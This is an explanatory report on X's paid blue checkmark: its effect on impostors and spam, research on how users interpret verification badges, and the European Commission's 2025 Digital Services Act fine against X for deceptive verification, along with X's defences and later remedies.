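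Losing the $8 fee on suspension added no deterrent, because honest subscribers paid the same $8. A large deposit, returned to users who behaved, would have deterred impostors more. An impostor would have risked losing $500, for example, while an honest user would have got the money back. But Twitter would have needed a reliable way to identify impostors, and the deposit would have excluded people who could not afford it.

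Removing impostors quickly reduces G, which helps against a scammer who needs days to find victims. It helped less in the Eli Lilly case, because the impostor reached a huge audience within a few hours and was probably not after money. A former Twitter employee acknowledged to the European Commission that a fee makes spam more expensive, but said $8 was trivial for national governments that try to influence elections.

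The fee also did not stop spammers from running bots without badges, since unbadged accounts could still post and reply in April 2023. The fee could deter bots only if unbadged accounts were less useful to spammers, and Twitter made them less useful through its ranking.

### Paying for a higher place

According to the European Commission, when Twitter relaunched the subscription in December 2022, it promised to rank subscribers higher in search results, mentions and replies so that readers would see less spam and fewer scams and bots. A popular post may have thousands of replies, and most readers see only the first few. X's software moves subscribers' replies towards the top. In October 2023 X split the subscription into three tiers. All three include the boost, which is larger in the more expensive tiers, but only the upper two, Premium and Premium+, include the blue check. X does not tell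 readers when a reply ranks higher because its author paid.

This ranking pushes unpaid bots down, as Musk intended, but it also makes a badge worth more to anyone who pays. If a cryptocurrency promoter earns $2 a month from replies that few people see and $20 from replies near the top, the boost adds $18 a month and makes the $8 monthly fee worth paying. The boost therefore deters spammers who would earn less than the fee from extra attention, but gives those who would earn more a reason to buy a badge.

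Customers also look for help in replies. The Commission cites a person who complained on X about a missing refund from a travel booking service. A blue-check account that looked like the company's then tried to defraud them. Before Twitter sold checkmarks, the badge would have been good evidence that the company had answered.

In July 2023, France's regulator of campaign spending barred political candidates from using the visibility boost that came with a paid checkmark in the six months before an election, because it regarded paid visibility as advertising.

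In 2026 the consumer organisation BEUC extended this objection to financial scams. It argued that X should label a subscriber's post as an advertisement when payment gives it extra reach. X treats such posts as ordinary ones, so they are missing from the public library of advertisements that European law requires large platforms to keep, and outsiders cannot check who paid to reach whom. BEUC also complained that a scammer could buy this reach for as little as $3 a month, as of July 2026. At that price, boosting 10,000 accounts would cost $30,000 a month instead of $80,000, and the fee would deter fewer spammers.

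BEUC's argument about advertising is persuasive, because readers have an interest in knowing when someone has paid to promote a post. Its account of how the boost works is less certain. BEUC reported that nearly all the accounts pushing dubious investments in the main feed had a blue check, but it gave no count. X told NewsGuard in 2023 that the boost covered replies and search results but not the home feed. If the $3 price is for the lowest tier, subscribers at that price get a better place in replies but no checkmark, so BEUC's complaints about reach and false credibility would apply to different subscriptions.

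### Identity checks for subscribers

X added a voluntary identity check in September 2023, in which an outside company, Au10tix, compares subscribers with their government documents. The check was available in the European Union by May 2024. Subscribers who pass get an extra line, "This account has been ID verified", in the window that opens when a reader clicks the badge. When the Commission examined the design in 2024, the window for other subscribers read "This account is verified", and both groups had the same badge beside their names.

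An impostor can skip X's identity check and still display the same mark in the timeline as someone who passed it. Honest users gain little from handing over a passport, since few readers will click to see the difference. If X had given ID-checked accounts their own mark, as it did for governments and companies, readers could have told them apart without opening a profile. But readers would have had to learn another meaning for a blue or nearly blue check, and surveys found that many people still believed the paid badge required proof of identity.

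During the first half of 2023, Meta began charging for verification on Facebook and Instagram and dropped its requirement that account holders be notable. But the Commission found that Meta Verified, the paid scheme for creators, required a government photo ID. To buy a badge as Senator Markey, Fowler would have needed a document in Markey's name. Meta showed that a platform can sell badges to ordinary users and still require proof of identity.

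By 2026, Meta was also trying to confirm subscribers' identities from their activity on its apps, so some may no longer need an identity document to subscribe.

There is little evidence on how well Meta Verified has worked. The Commission compared Meta's rules with X's to show how far X had departed from the rest of the industry, but it did not count impostors and expressly left open whether Meta's scheme complied with the law. Meta's rules would have stopped the simplest fakes of November 2022, but it is unknown how many people have passed its identity check with forged or borrowed documents.

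## What users think a badge means

When Twitter began selling its badge, it changed the rules for getting one but kept the blue checkmark, which gave researchers an unusual chance to study how people interpret it. A badge can protect readers only if they notice it, know roughly what the platform checked, and let that affect what they believe or do. The evidence conflicts on whether badges change readers' beliefs or behavior.

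### Whether people notice the mark

In 2018, when Twitter still vetted accounts, Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues recruited 2,041 Americans for *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (2019) through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They showed each person one invented tweet from an invented account. About a third saw a blue check beside the name, a third saw the words "Verified account", and a third saw neither. Later the researchers showed each person two versions of the tweet side by side and asked which one they had seen.

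Overall, 57% chose correctly, but only 33% were sure of their answer, and some of the others were probably guessing. People recalled the words (63%) more often than the check (53%), perhaps because the words were new to them. These participants had been paid to read a single tweet, so people scrolling through a feed probably notice less. Ofcom's *User ID verification* (2025) reports that fewer than half the participants in a British trial noticed the blue tick.

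### Whether people know the rule

Most people understood the old Twitter badge. In a study by Vaidya and colleagues, 74% of participants wrote, before being given any explanation, that the badge meant Twitter had confirmed the account belonged to whoever it named. Only 6% thought it made the account a more trustworthy source.

Xiao and colleagues surveyed 299 American adults in January 2023, about a month after Twitter relaunched the paid badge. The sample matched the US population in age, gender and race. When asked to explain in their own words what a verified badge meant, 61% said that the account holder was who they claimed to be. About 9% mentioned payment, and 7% mentioned credibility.

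The researchers then asked people to tick the requirements for a badge from a list of nine. For Twitter's blue check, 52% ticked confirmation of identity, which Twitter no longer required, and 57% ticked payment. The shares total 109%, so at least 25 people ticked both. They knew about the fee and assumed an identity check came with it, which is how Meta's paid badge worked when it launched soon afterwards.

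The mistake about identity was easy to make, because the question was about current rules while legacy badges were still on display and looked the same as the paid ones. Twitter's newer colours confused people more. Only 9% knew that a gold check marked a business, and 5% that a grey one marked a government body or official, but both colours were only weeks old at the time.

The paper's data barely support its summary's suggestion that older people and those with less digital experience may be modestly more likely to misunderstand the blue check. Neither link was statistically significant, and the link with age disappeared once the researchers accounted for other factors. Among the quarter of people with the lowest digital literacy scores, 48% believed that Twitter checked identity, compared with 47% of the quarter with the highest. The scores relied on people rating their own knowledge.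 A quarter of those aged 18 to 27 claimed some understanding of "Proxypod", a term the researchers had made up, compared with 12% of those aged 58 or over.

Another weakness of the survey is that 263 of the 299 respondents failed a question meant to catch people who weren't reading carefully. Xiao and colleagues blamed the question's confusing wording, because the written answers showed that people had paid attention, and they kept everyone in the sample. The European Commission later drew on the survey in its case against X.

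Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024), in *I can say I’m John Travolta…but I’m not John Travolta*, surveyed 1,600 Americans in 2023, asking half to describe Twitter's requirements for a badge and half to describe Facebook's. Only 25% said that Twitter confirmed identity, against 54% for Facebook, so people had some idea that the two schemes differed. But 56% mentioned payment for Twitter and only 10% for Facebook, although Meta had also begun selling badges by then. About 18% in each group thought the badge meant that the user had confirmed details such as a phone number or email address, which would help to keep out bots.

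In October 2023 the polling firm YouGov conducted a survey for NewsGuard (2023) that asked X users about the blue check. Sixty percent did not know that the mark essentially meant the account had paid. A quarter thought it meant the account was authentic, and 16% thought it meant the account was more credible. MediaPost's *Study Finds Most X Users Don't Know Blue Verification Marks Are Paid* gives the sample as 670. NewsGuard sells its own ratings of news sources, so it has an interest in showing that platforms' marks mislead people.

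### Who bought the badge

Misunderstandings like these make a badge worth buying for anyone who wants to look vetted. Xiao and colleagues collected 15 million English-language tweets from October 2022. They compared the posting accounts' status in early November, before badge sales began, with their status on 10 January 2023.

By January, about 23,300 accounts without a legacy badge had subscribed. So had 438 legacy holders, about 2% of them, who had little reason to pay while they still had their old badges. About 19,800 other accounts still showed a legacy check, so just over half of the accounts with a blue check in this sample had paid for it two months after the badge first went on sale. The sample leans towards people who tweet a lot, and Twitter was selling subscriptions in only five countries at the time.

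To see what kinds of account had subscribed, the researchers read the tweets of a few hundred accounts chosen at random.

| Type of account | Paid badge (157) | Legacy badge (173) | All accounts (149) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 58% | 58% | 78% |
| Influencer | 19% | 25% | 7% |
| Business | 17% | 19% | 5% |
| Journalist | 1% | 36% | 0% |
| Government | 0% | 8% | 0% |

An account could fall into more than one category. Impostors had often copied journalists and public bodies, but almost none of them were in the paid group. Government bodies could get a free grey check instead, but journalists had no free alternative.

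The link between promoting cryptocurrency and buying a badge, mentioned in the previous section, comes from this hand-read sample, not from the full set of accounts. Subscribers were also more likely than other users to support conservative politicians and to praise Musk. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the cryptocurrency promoters were exploiting the public's misunderstanding of the badge. That is plausible, but promoters may also have wanted the higher ranking in replies that came with the subscription.

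### Whether a badge changes what people believe or do

Vaidya and colleagues asked people how the tweet would affect their behaviour, for example whether they would eat at a restaurant it reviewed or drink less coffee. The badge made almost no difference. Their experiment was large enough to have a 78% chance of detecting a small effect, and an earlier one in 2017, with 748 people, gave the same result. The subject of the tweet affected people's answers far more than the badge did.

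In August 2023, Neely and Witkowski showed 534 social media users in Florida real X posts about vaccines by two doctors, with the blue check edited out for about half of the viewers (*Social Media Authentication and Users’ Assessments of Health Information*, 2024). The badge had no significant effect on whether people thought the posts were accurate or would follow the doctors. Trust in public health officials had a very large effect, and Republicans were less likely than Democrats to believe either post.

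Powers and colleagues showed each participant two posts that contradicted each other, only one of which had a badge, and had them choose the one more likely to be correct. The researchers assigned the badge at random, so if it had no influence, people should have picked the post with the badge about half the time.

| Experiment | What people said | With badge | Without badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaidya and colleagues, 2018 | Would act on the tweet | 53.1% | 51.2% |
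| Neely and Witkowski, COVID-19 vaccine post | Confident it is accurate | 58.3% | 55.2% |
| Neely and Witkowski, measles vaccine post | Confident it is accurate | 59.9% | 54.7% |
| Powers and colleagues | This post is the correct one | 43.9% | 24.1% |

The remaining 32% in the last experiment thought both posts equally likely to be correct. The badge swayed younger people most, with 52% of those under 30 favouring the post that had it, compared with 24% of those over 70. Worries about gullible older users may therefore be misplaced here.

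Two other studies found that badges had some influence. Ofcom reports that a tick made little difference to how people responded to general content, but that people were more likely to follow verified accounts that posted about politics. Li, Huusko and colleagues (2025) had people rate tweets through a browser plug-in during a week-long field study, and found that the author's verification status heavily influenced how credible a tweet seemed.

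### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because some studies ask people about badges while others test how people respond to them. Vaidya and colleagues contrast their results with a 2012 questionnaire by Morris and colleagues, whose respondents rated the verification seal as an important sign of credibility. When Vaidya and colleagues asked people to explain their reaction to a tweet, only 1.4% mentioned the badge or its absence. After the researchers drew attention to the badge, 45% did. People can sincerely say that a badge matters to them and still ignore it when they read.

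The experiments also differ in how useful a badge could reasonably be. One of the invented accounts in Vaidya's experiment belonged to "Mark Shields, MD", who warned about coffee. A badge would confirm that he was Mark Shields, but that is little help to a reader who has never heard of him, so ignoring it was sensible. The null result is encouraging evidence that people don't confuse authenticity with accuracy, but it doesn't show that badges fail against impersonation.

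One pair of posts that Powers and colleagues used comes closer to that problem. Two accounts claimed to be the same town's police department, and one announced a bomb threat that the other denied. At most one of them could be the real department, so knowing which was genuine would nearly settle which post to believe. In the other pair, two doctors disagreed about coffee, and both could have been real. The badge had more influence in the police case, as one would expect if people were using it to judge identity.

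People in that experiment also saw the posts side by side, with few other differences to go on. The researchers call this a best case, since a reader would usually meet the two posts at different times, if at all. Neely and Witkowski's study, by contrast, could easily have missed a real effect of three to five percentage points, because with about 267 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of around eight points. All their comparisons of accuracy and following slightly favoured the badge.

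The field study by Li and colleagues is harder to interpret because badges were not assigned at random. Verified accounts have often been more famous and had more followers, so people who rated their tweets as credible may have been responding to the author's reputation rather than the badge. Asking people to rate tweets all week would also make them pay more attention to badges and signs of reputation.

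None of these experiments showed people a familiar person's real account alongside an impostor's, the situation badges were invented for. The best evidence on that situation still comes from actual cases, such as the world leaders who tagged the unbadged @PutinRF_Eng. These cases suggest that people often overlook a missing badge. Babbs cites Ofcom research from March 2023 in which people's favourite measure against scams was a warning that a message came from an unverified source. Stated preferences are weak evidence, but warnings also worked better than reassuring marks in the browser experiments.

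### What happens when someone explains the rule

When Vaidya and colleagues showed participants Twitter's own definition of the badge, the share who described it correctly rose from 74% to 84%. However, the share who mistook it for a sign of reliability also rose slightly, from 5.9% to 6.9%. That increase could be chance, but in the 2017 experiment the same misreading rose from 5.8% to 9.4%, which was statistically significant.

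*Virtual lab coats*, a pair of studies on badges for professional credentials, found a similar problem. At first the badges had no predictable effect. Once the researchers had explained them, people treated proof of who the author was as a sign that the message was true. They also believed authors more even when the verified credential had nothing to do with the subject.

Powers and colleagues gave each participant one of eight invented rules for the badge, then showed them the contradictory posts again. At the start, only 44% had favoured the post with the badge. Afterwards, 78% favoured it under a rule that required a government document, and 72% did under one that required only a confirmed phone number or email address. The stricter rule made a difference of six percentage points, while reading and answering questions about badges seems to have had a much larger effect. Some people may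 have guessed what the researchers were interested in. Still, Powers and colleagues warn that a scammer could use the same effect by pointing to their own badge.

Limiting badges to well-known accounts raised the share from 69% to 81%. Charging for them made no significant difference to belief, but only 43% of people found a paid scheme at least slightly acceptable, compared with 64% for a free one.

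An unchecked claim can work as well as a badge. In an online experiment with people from 27 countries, *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that X posts seemed more credible when the author's display name included a professional title, which anyone can add. Vaidya and colleagues had found no such effect when they added "MD" to the name of the coffee tweet's author, but they had asked whether people would change their habits, which is a harder test than whether a post seems credible.

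### Whether people learn a new meaning

Defenders of a redefined badge can argue that confusion is temporary. People once learned that a blue check meant a vetted celebrity, and they may eventually learn that it means a subscription. Powers and colleagues saw signs of this, because far fewer of their participants than of Xiao's believed that Twitter checked identity, but they noted that the two surveys are not directly comparable.

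| Survey | How people answered | Twitter checks identity | Twitter charges | Facebook checks identity | Facebook charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, January 2023 | Ticked items on a list | 52% | 57% | 75% | 9% |
| Powers and colleagues, later in 2023 | Wrote their own answer | 25% | 56% | 54% | 10% |

Belief that Facebook checked identity fell by 21 percentage points between the surveys, although Facebook still required a check. The likely reason is that people tick more items on a list than they think to write down, which could also explain most of Twitter's 26-point fall. But belief in Twitter's check fell by half, compared with just over a quarter for Facebook's, so some people probably did learn of the change at Twitter.

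The YouGov poll is less encouraging. In October 2023, about 40% of X users knew about the payment, no more than in either earlier survey, though YouGov also worded its question differently. Asking the same questions every year would show more reliably than these comparisons whether awareness is changing.

If users did learn what Twitter's new badge meant, they had unusual help, because news outlets covered the changes for months. Meta's switch to paid badges attracted much less attention, and few people knew about it. A platform that quietly changes its rule can't expect users to find out. The rules also keep changing. X has added an optional identity check and Facebook a free selfie badge, so someone who had learned that a blue check means payment would now be wrong about some badges.

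Knowing a platform's rule for badges may not change how much they influence people. In the experiment by Powers and colleagues, people described Twitter's and Facebook's requirements very differently, yet the badge influenced them about equally. Before reading any rule, 43.8% of those who saw Twitter posts favoured the post with the badge, compared with 44.0% of those who saw Facebook posts.

### Marks beside AI accounts

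Few studies of badges have looked at accounts run by AI. The closest work is on AI ratings of news. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) found that credibility signals from AI affected people's view of headlines more than signals from institutions did. Across more than 21,000 judgements, the number of likes, shares and comments had no reliable effect on how accurate a headline seemed.

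A paid badge on an AI account could make some users more confident that they are talking to a person. In a survey by Powers and colleagues, nearly one in five people thought a badge meant that the platform had checked contact details, and many of that group saw this as a way to keep out bots. But a subscription and a phone number don't show that a human is writing the posts.

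## The European Union's case against X, 2023 to 2026

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, fined X €45 million for deceiving users with its blue checkmark. Two other breaches, over advertising records and researchers' access to data, brought the total to €120 million. These were the first fines under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Surveys had not established how many people misread the badge, and the Commission had to decide how much that mattered in law.

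The Commission announced the fine in a press release but did not publish its reasoning. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, recounts that EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, asked for the text in early January. The Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released a copy later that month, with some figures blacked out. The Commission still had not published the text at the end of March, and told the group that doing so might make companies less willing to cooperate with investigations.

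### What Article 25 forbids

Article 25 of the DSA bars platforms from designing or running an interface in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users, or that otherwise seriously impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Recital 67, part of the law's explanatory preamble, calls such designs dark patterns and includes those that mislead "either on purpose or in effect". The Commission could therefore find a breach without proving that X meant to deceive users, but it had to show intent or negligence to impose a fine.

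The ban has applied to X since 28 August 2023, four months after the Commission designated it a very large online platform, meaning a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission cited the fake Eli Lilly account and the other impostors of November 2022 as background, since they appeared before the ban applied to X. It punished X for how the company presented its checkmark later, when subscribers already had to confirm a phone number and pass a review.

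The Commission opened formal proceedings in December 2023 and sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024. X replied that September. The Commission treated Elon Musk and his companies as part of the provider, but Musk did not send a reply of his own.

### An old sign for a weaker check

The European Commission's main finding was that X had kept the look of Twitter's old badge after replacing the check behind it. The Commission compared a screenshot from 2009 with one from 2024, and both showed a nearly identical blue badge and the word "verified". Twitter had required accounts to be active, notable and authentic, while X required them to be complete, active, secure and "non-deceptive".

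Replacing "authentic" with "non-deceptive" made the biggest difference. An authentic account has to belong to the person it names, which rules out an account called "Anonymous Joe". Under the "non-deceptive" standard, that account can have a badge as long as it doesn't pose as somebody else. The Commission gave the real example of a subscriber with the handle @EcomDonaldDuck.

The Commission worried less about accounts like a cartoon duck, which few people would take for a vetted public figure, than about a foreign government inventing an ordinary citizen, with a plausible name and face, to comment on an election. Such an account copies no real person, so a reviewer looking for impersonation would find little. Readers who remember the old badge might assume somebody had confirmed the citizen exists.

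The Commission made the old scheme sound better than it was. It wrote that users had been able to rely on the badge for more than 13 years, and that holders had to apply and confirm who they were. For much of that time Twitter chose the accounts itself and took no public applications, and in 2021 it gave badges to six fake accounts. The old scheme still differed from X's, because Twitter did try to establish who ran an account before giving it a badge, while X asked most subscribers only for a phone number and a payment card.

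### A review of 53 to 79 seconds

X told the Commission that it automatically compared each applicant's name and picture with those of accounts that already had the badge, and that staff then looked for signs of impersonation. The automated check could catch an impostor only if the real person also had a badge. Fewer than 5% of legacy badge holders had subscribed by the time Twitter removed the old badges in April 2023, so the comparison may have left out many of the people impostors were most likely to copy.

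The Commission then worked out how long the staff could have spent on each account. X had supplied the number of reviewers and the number of accounts they reviewed between 28 August 2023 and 26 January 2024 (the Commission misprints the second year as 2023). The sum was:

longest possible average review = (number of reviewers × hours each could have worked) ÷ number of accounts

The Commission assumed that every reviewer worked full-time on reviews alone. A 40-hour week gives 53 seconds per account, and a 60-hour week gives 79 seconds. Both figures are upper limits, since any reviewer with other duties had less time. The numbers of reviewers and accounts are redacted, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation, but 53 seconds per account in a 40-hour week (144,000 seconds) implies that each reviewer handled about 2,700 accounts a week. Staff also re-examined accounts whose profiles had changed,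 and the Commission did not say whether it counted those.

X said that people reviewed applications "to a varying degree", so the average may combine a few seconds on most accounts with several minutes on suspicious ones. A minute is enough to notice that an account with a drug company's name and logo is probably not the drug company, but too short to establish who an unknown person is, particularly when the applicant has supplied no evidence. The average is therefore better evidence for the Commission's narrower claim, that X had no basis for telling readers "This account is verified", than for the idea that X could not catch obvious impostors.

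### Other platforms and boosted replies

The Commission also argued that X had departed from industry-wide practice. It reproduced a table by Xiao and colleagues comparing platforms' rules in January 2023, and noted that every other scheme in the table required authenticity. Even Meta's paid badge involved an identity check.

This argument will probably weaken with time. Seven months after the decision, Meta launched Facebook Verified, which does not establish who the user is. If more platforms adopt badges like that, a regulator will find it harder to show that a checkmark has a settled meaning. The argument from Twitter's history does not have this problem, because X inherited both the checkmark and the users who had learned what it meant on Twitter.

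The Commission argued that the paid boost for subscribers' replies made the deception worse. Accounts with legacy badges had drawn attention because their owners were well known. X now gave similar prominence to anyone who paid, so a reader who saw a badged reply near the top could reasonably think other users had found it interesting. The Commission called this simulated notability. Its reasoning is sound, but it did not measure how many readers drew that conclusion.

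The Commission also collected cases of fraud, including six analyses by Conspirador Norteño, the data scientist who had spotted the fake accounts of 2021. One described badged accounts that posted cryptocurrency spam made to look like advertisements. The Commission did not estimate how common such accounts were. It said the infringement was not about impersonation "as such", so it did not need to show that the new badge had increased fraud.

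### What X knew

The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. In papers supporting its August 2023 assessment, X wrote that a subscriber's checkmark was meant to indicate that "a real human operates an account". The checkmark was not good evidence of that. X also wrote that some users "may mistakenly interpret this" as proof of identity and allow such accounts "undue influence over their civic beliefs", which comes close to conceding the Commission's case.

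X also told the Commission that it had done no research or A/B testing on how users understood the badge. An A/B test shows different designs to randomly chosen groups and compares what they do, as Google did when it hid company names from 1% of Chrome users. X could have replaced "verified" with "subscriber" for a small random share of its users, then asked them and other users what the mark meant. The company had good reason to run such a test, because Twitter's staff had warned of confusion before the 2022 launch.

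X's tool for reporting impostors is also weak evidence. The Commission treated it as an implicit admission that X's initial review was unreliable, but every large platform needs such a tool, however good its checks are, and Twitter relied on users' complaints under the old scheme too.

X did explain the badge's new meaning on a help page, but to reach it from the feed, a reader had to open the account's profile, click the badge and then click "Learn more" in the window that appeared. A reader who never doubted the badge had no reason to do this. The Commission objected that the page was too far from the feed and that it listed X's eligibility rules without plainly stating that "verified" no longer meant what it meant elsewhere.

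Finally, the Commission noted that X earned money from the confusion, because the old badge's reputation helped sell subscriptions. The window that opened from the badge included the prompt "Upgrade to get verified".

### X's defences

X contested the findings on ten grounds. It argued first that Article 25 was unclear and that the Commission should have issued guidelines before bringing a case. The Commission replied that the law allows but does not require guidelines, and that waiting for them would delay enforcement. X's complaint about fairness was reasonable, since nobody had yet received a decision under the DSA. The Commission partly accepted this and counted the law's novelty as a reason for a lower fine.

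X also disputed the Commission's reading of the word "decisions". It said that seeing a badge does not require a user to decide anything, and that the Commission's reading would put "virtually every online interface" at risk. The Commission answered that Article 25 does not apply to practices already covered by the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which deals with consumers' purchases. Article 25 must therefore protect other kinds of decisions, such as whether to believe that an account is authentic. The Commission agreed that the article should not cover every minor design choice, but said that knowing who is speaking is central to a service that presents itself as a source of news.

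That answer is persuasive about readers, but it makes the Commission's point about money harder to defend. Using the old badge's reputation to sell subscriptions to consumers is a commercial practice, so the directive may already cover it. If it does, Article 25 does not apply.

X's most practical defence was that the public already knew about the change, because the press had covered it heavily, X had announced it, and the help pages explained it. Germany's digital regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had told the Commission at an early stage that the explanation was transparent and that "a certain awareness should be present". The Commission replied that the coverage was mostly in English, while people may use X in any of the EU's 24 official languages, and that most of it had appeared between 2023 and early 2024, so new users would have missed it. The Commission also pointed out that, if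 press coverage were a defence, a company could escape the ban by deceiving people so blatantly that newspapers wrote about it.

The German regulator had called for the Commission to check its information independently, and the Commission considered the regulator's assessment cursory. The polls do not settle the dispute. In October 2023, about 40% of X users knew that the mark essentially meant payment, so its new meaning was neither secret nor common knowledge.

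X then argued that the Commission had never tested whether the average European user was deceived. The Commission replied that it did not need to when the infringement is obvious, and that calling accounts verified when nobody has verified them is obviously deceptive. It cited the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, whose preamble states that the "average consumer" test "is not a statistical test" and that authorities may use their own judgement.

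The evidence is probably thinnest on what users understood. The Commission criticised X for not testing this, but also declined to test it. It borrowed the directive's test for an average consumer after rejecting the directive's narrower idea of a decision. Neither move is legally contradictory, because a platform that changes a familiar sign can fairly be expected to check the effect, and the Commission borrowed the test by analogy. But a survey of a few thousand Europeans would have cost little in a two-year investigation and would have made the finding much harder to attack.

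The Commission's evidence included an American survey by Xiao and colleagues, in which about half of respondents thought that Twitter still checked identity. X objected that the survey was the work of three students and their supervisor, had not been peer reviewed, used a small American sample, and was carried out before the DSA applied to X. The Commission replied that a leading security conference had since accepted the paper after peer review, that an author's seniority does not affect whether a method is sound, and that the survey was one piece of evidence among many.

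X was wrong about peer review but right about the sample and the date. The YouGov poll of October 2023 would have met the objection about the date. The Commission relied too heavily on the survey in places. It repeated the survey's poorly supported suggestion about older users and presented the survey's finding on cryptocurrency promoters as if it were based on millions of accounts.

X accused the Commission of ignoring the experiment in which Vaidya and colleagues found that a badge barely affected a tweet's credibility. The Commission replied that its case concerned who runs an account, and that whether people believe the posts is a separate question. The Commission is right, but this distinction limits what it can claim. If badges hardly change what people believe, a misleading one may do little harm in most cases and serious harm mainly when a reader needs to know that an account is genuine,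 such as when asking a company for a refund.

X next pointed to problems with the old scheme. Twitter had paused verification in 2017 because the badge confused people, and had stopped taking applications in 2021 after a surge in requests and the mistaken approval of some fake accounts. The Commission replied that it had never called the old scheme perfect, only a good-faith effort. It added that if Twitter had struggled to check people properly in 2021, X knew how hard the work was when it offered badges to anyone who paid.

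X also argued that every verification system makes mistakes, and that its policy was meant to reduce fake accounts. The Commission accepted that lowering the proportion of fakes might be "a reasonable and even desirable approach", but it objected to the wording. "This account is verified" is an unqualified statement about an account, while a fee and a phone check may make that account only somewhat less likely to be fake.

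X's complaint about the use of its risk assessment deserves more weight than the Commission gave it. X warned that platforms will write less candid assessments if regulators quote them as evidence. The Commission replied that ignoring the assessments would turn them into a formality. Both concerns are real, and lawyers at other platforms have presumably noticed that X's most candid sentence about the badge became some of the strongest evidence against the company.

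### What the decision does not require

The DSA does not require platforms to verify their users, as X argued and the Commission agreed. The Commission wrote that its finding did not impose a duty to verify or any particular method. X may still sell subscriptions, let people post anonymously and give subscribers a mark, but it may not describe or display the mark in a way that makes readers think X has checked something it has not.

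X could therefore comply either by requiring an identity check for every blue checkmark or by keeping its existing check and giving subscribers a mark that nobody would mistake for verification. The second option costs less and would stop the mark from misleading people, but it wouldn't help a user find the genuine account of a hospital or a senator.

The Commission listed four changes it considered necessary, but left X to propose how to make them. X had 60 working days to submit its proposals and 90 to end the infringement. After that the Commission could impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of X's average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day of delay.

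### The fine

The €120 million fine consisted of €45 million for the checkmark, €40 million for restricting researchers' access to public data, and €35 million for the inadequate advertising library. The Commission considered the checkmark breach the most serious in nature because it harmed users directly. It added that the breach had lasted at least 27 months on a service with roughly 95 million to 109 million monthly users in the EU.

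The DSA caps each fine at 6% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover. X gave turnover only for X Holdings, one of its parent companies, and the figure is redacted. The Commission treated everything Musk ultimately controls as the relevant business, which would put the cap far higher. It said the fine was below the cap on either basis.

The €45 million fine comes to about €1.7 million a month over 27 months, roughly what 240,000 subscribers pay at $8 each. The Commission said the fine should take account of X's subscription revenue but gave no figure for it, so outsiders can't tell whether the fine exceeded what X earned from the deception. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, argues that large platforms probably worry more about having to expose their internal workings than about fines of this size. He also notes that outside researchers could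 reproduce most of the Commission's evidence, except the calculation of review times.

### The banner of 2025

X had tried to answer the Commission before the decision. From 18 May to 23 September 2025, it showed users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) a banner about the checkmark in all the area's languages. According to Verdict, a technology news site, the banner explained that subscribers received the badge "regardless of perceived notability". A person familiar with the matter said the banner was meant to show that X had ended the alleged infringement.

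X counted more than 90 million unique impressions of the banner, close to its monthly audience in the EU, which largely answered the objection that most Europeans had never been told. The Commission was not satisfied, because X showed the banner to each person only once and for a limited period, and left the badge and its wording unchanged. Anyone who joined in October would have seen the same badge without any notice. Experiments on badges also support the Commission's position, because knowing a platform's rule did little to weaken its badge's influence.

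### From "verified" to "premium"

In March 2026 Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026) reported that X had submitted remedies for the checkmark. Neither X nor the Commission described them. In AFP's *X offers changes to blue checkmarks to EU* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would "carefully assess" the proposal. *EU Proceedings Against X*, a comment published by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, welcomed reports that people would no longer be able to buy the badge "just like that" and urged the Commission to publish the details.

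X then made a smaller change. The Irish Examiner's *'Spoiler: it’s business as usual'* reports that X stopped calling blue-check users "verified" in Europe and now calls them "premium". The headline comes from X's notice, which explained the change and blamed it on the Commission. Subscribers still get the blue checkmark.

| Change the Commission considered necessary | What X had done by July 2026 |
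|---|---|
| Stop calling users verified without a reliable check | Replaced "verified" with "premium" in Europe |
| Explain the checkmark more prominently and directly | Explained the new wording on a help page |
| Stop misleading amplification of badged accounts | According to BEUC, still boosted subscribers' posts without an advertising label |
| Announce and promote the changes to users | Published a notice that promised "business as usual" |

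Dropping the word "verified" removes the most obvious false statement, but it does much less about the Commission's other complaint, that readers in the feed see only a blue check with thirteen years of history. Most people never open the window where the wording appears, and a check mark suggests that somebody has checked something, whatever the wording says. BEUC still described the mark as "a badge that looks trustworthy but isn't" at the end of July.

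Two weeks earlier, on 15 July, the Commission had accepted an action plan from X that covers only two of the three violations behind the fine. Some headlines had given the impression that the dispute was over, and BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) described the plan as one to correct the violations that had led to the fine. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised a better advertising library and easier access to public data for researchers. The announcement does not mention the checkmark, and BSS notes the switch to "premium" without saying whether the Commission had approved it.

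The omission follows from the DSA, which limits enhanced supervision to duties specific to very large platforms, such as the advertising library and data access. For those, X needed an action plan and an independent audit, and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had to give an opinion. The Board found the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. X has six months to carry it out, until about mid-January 2027. The checkmark falls under Article 25, which applies to platforms of every size, so only the Commission assesses its remedy, without an audit or a Board opinion. It has so far done this in private.

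### The challenge in court

X asked the EU's General Court in February 2026 to annul the decision. The action plan does not affect that case. An appeal does not suspend the fine, but X could provide a financial guarantee instead of paying while it waits for a judgment. The Commission declined to tell reporters which option X had chosen, according to Alaphilippe, who thought this wasted a chance to show that the law worked.

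On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X in court. Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, accused the Commission of trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Regnier replied that the Commission had "a lot of evidence" and would leave the matter to the court. The case was still pending then.

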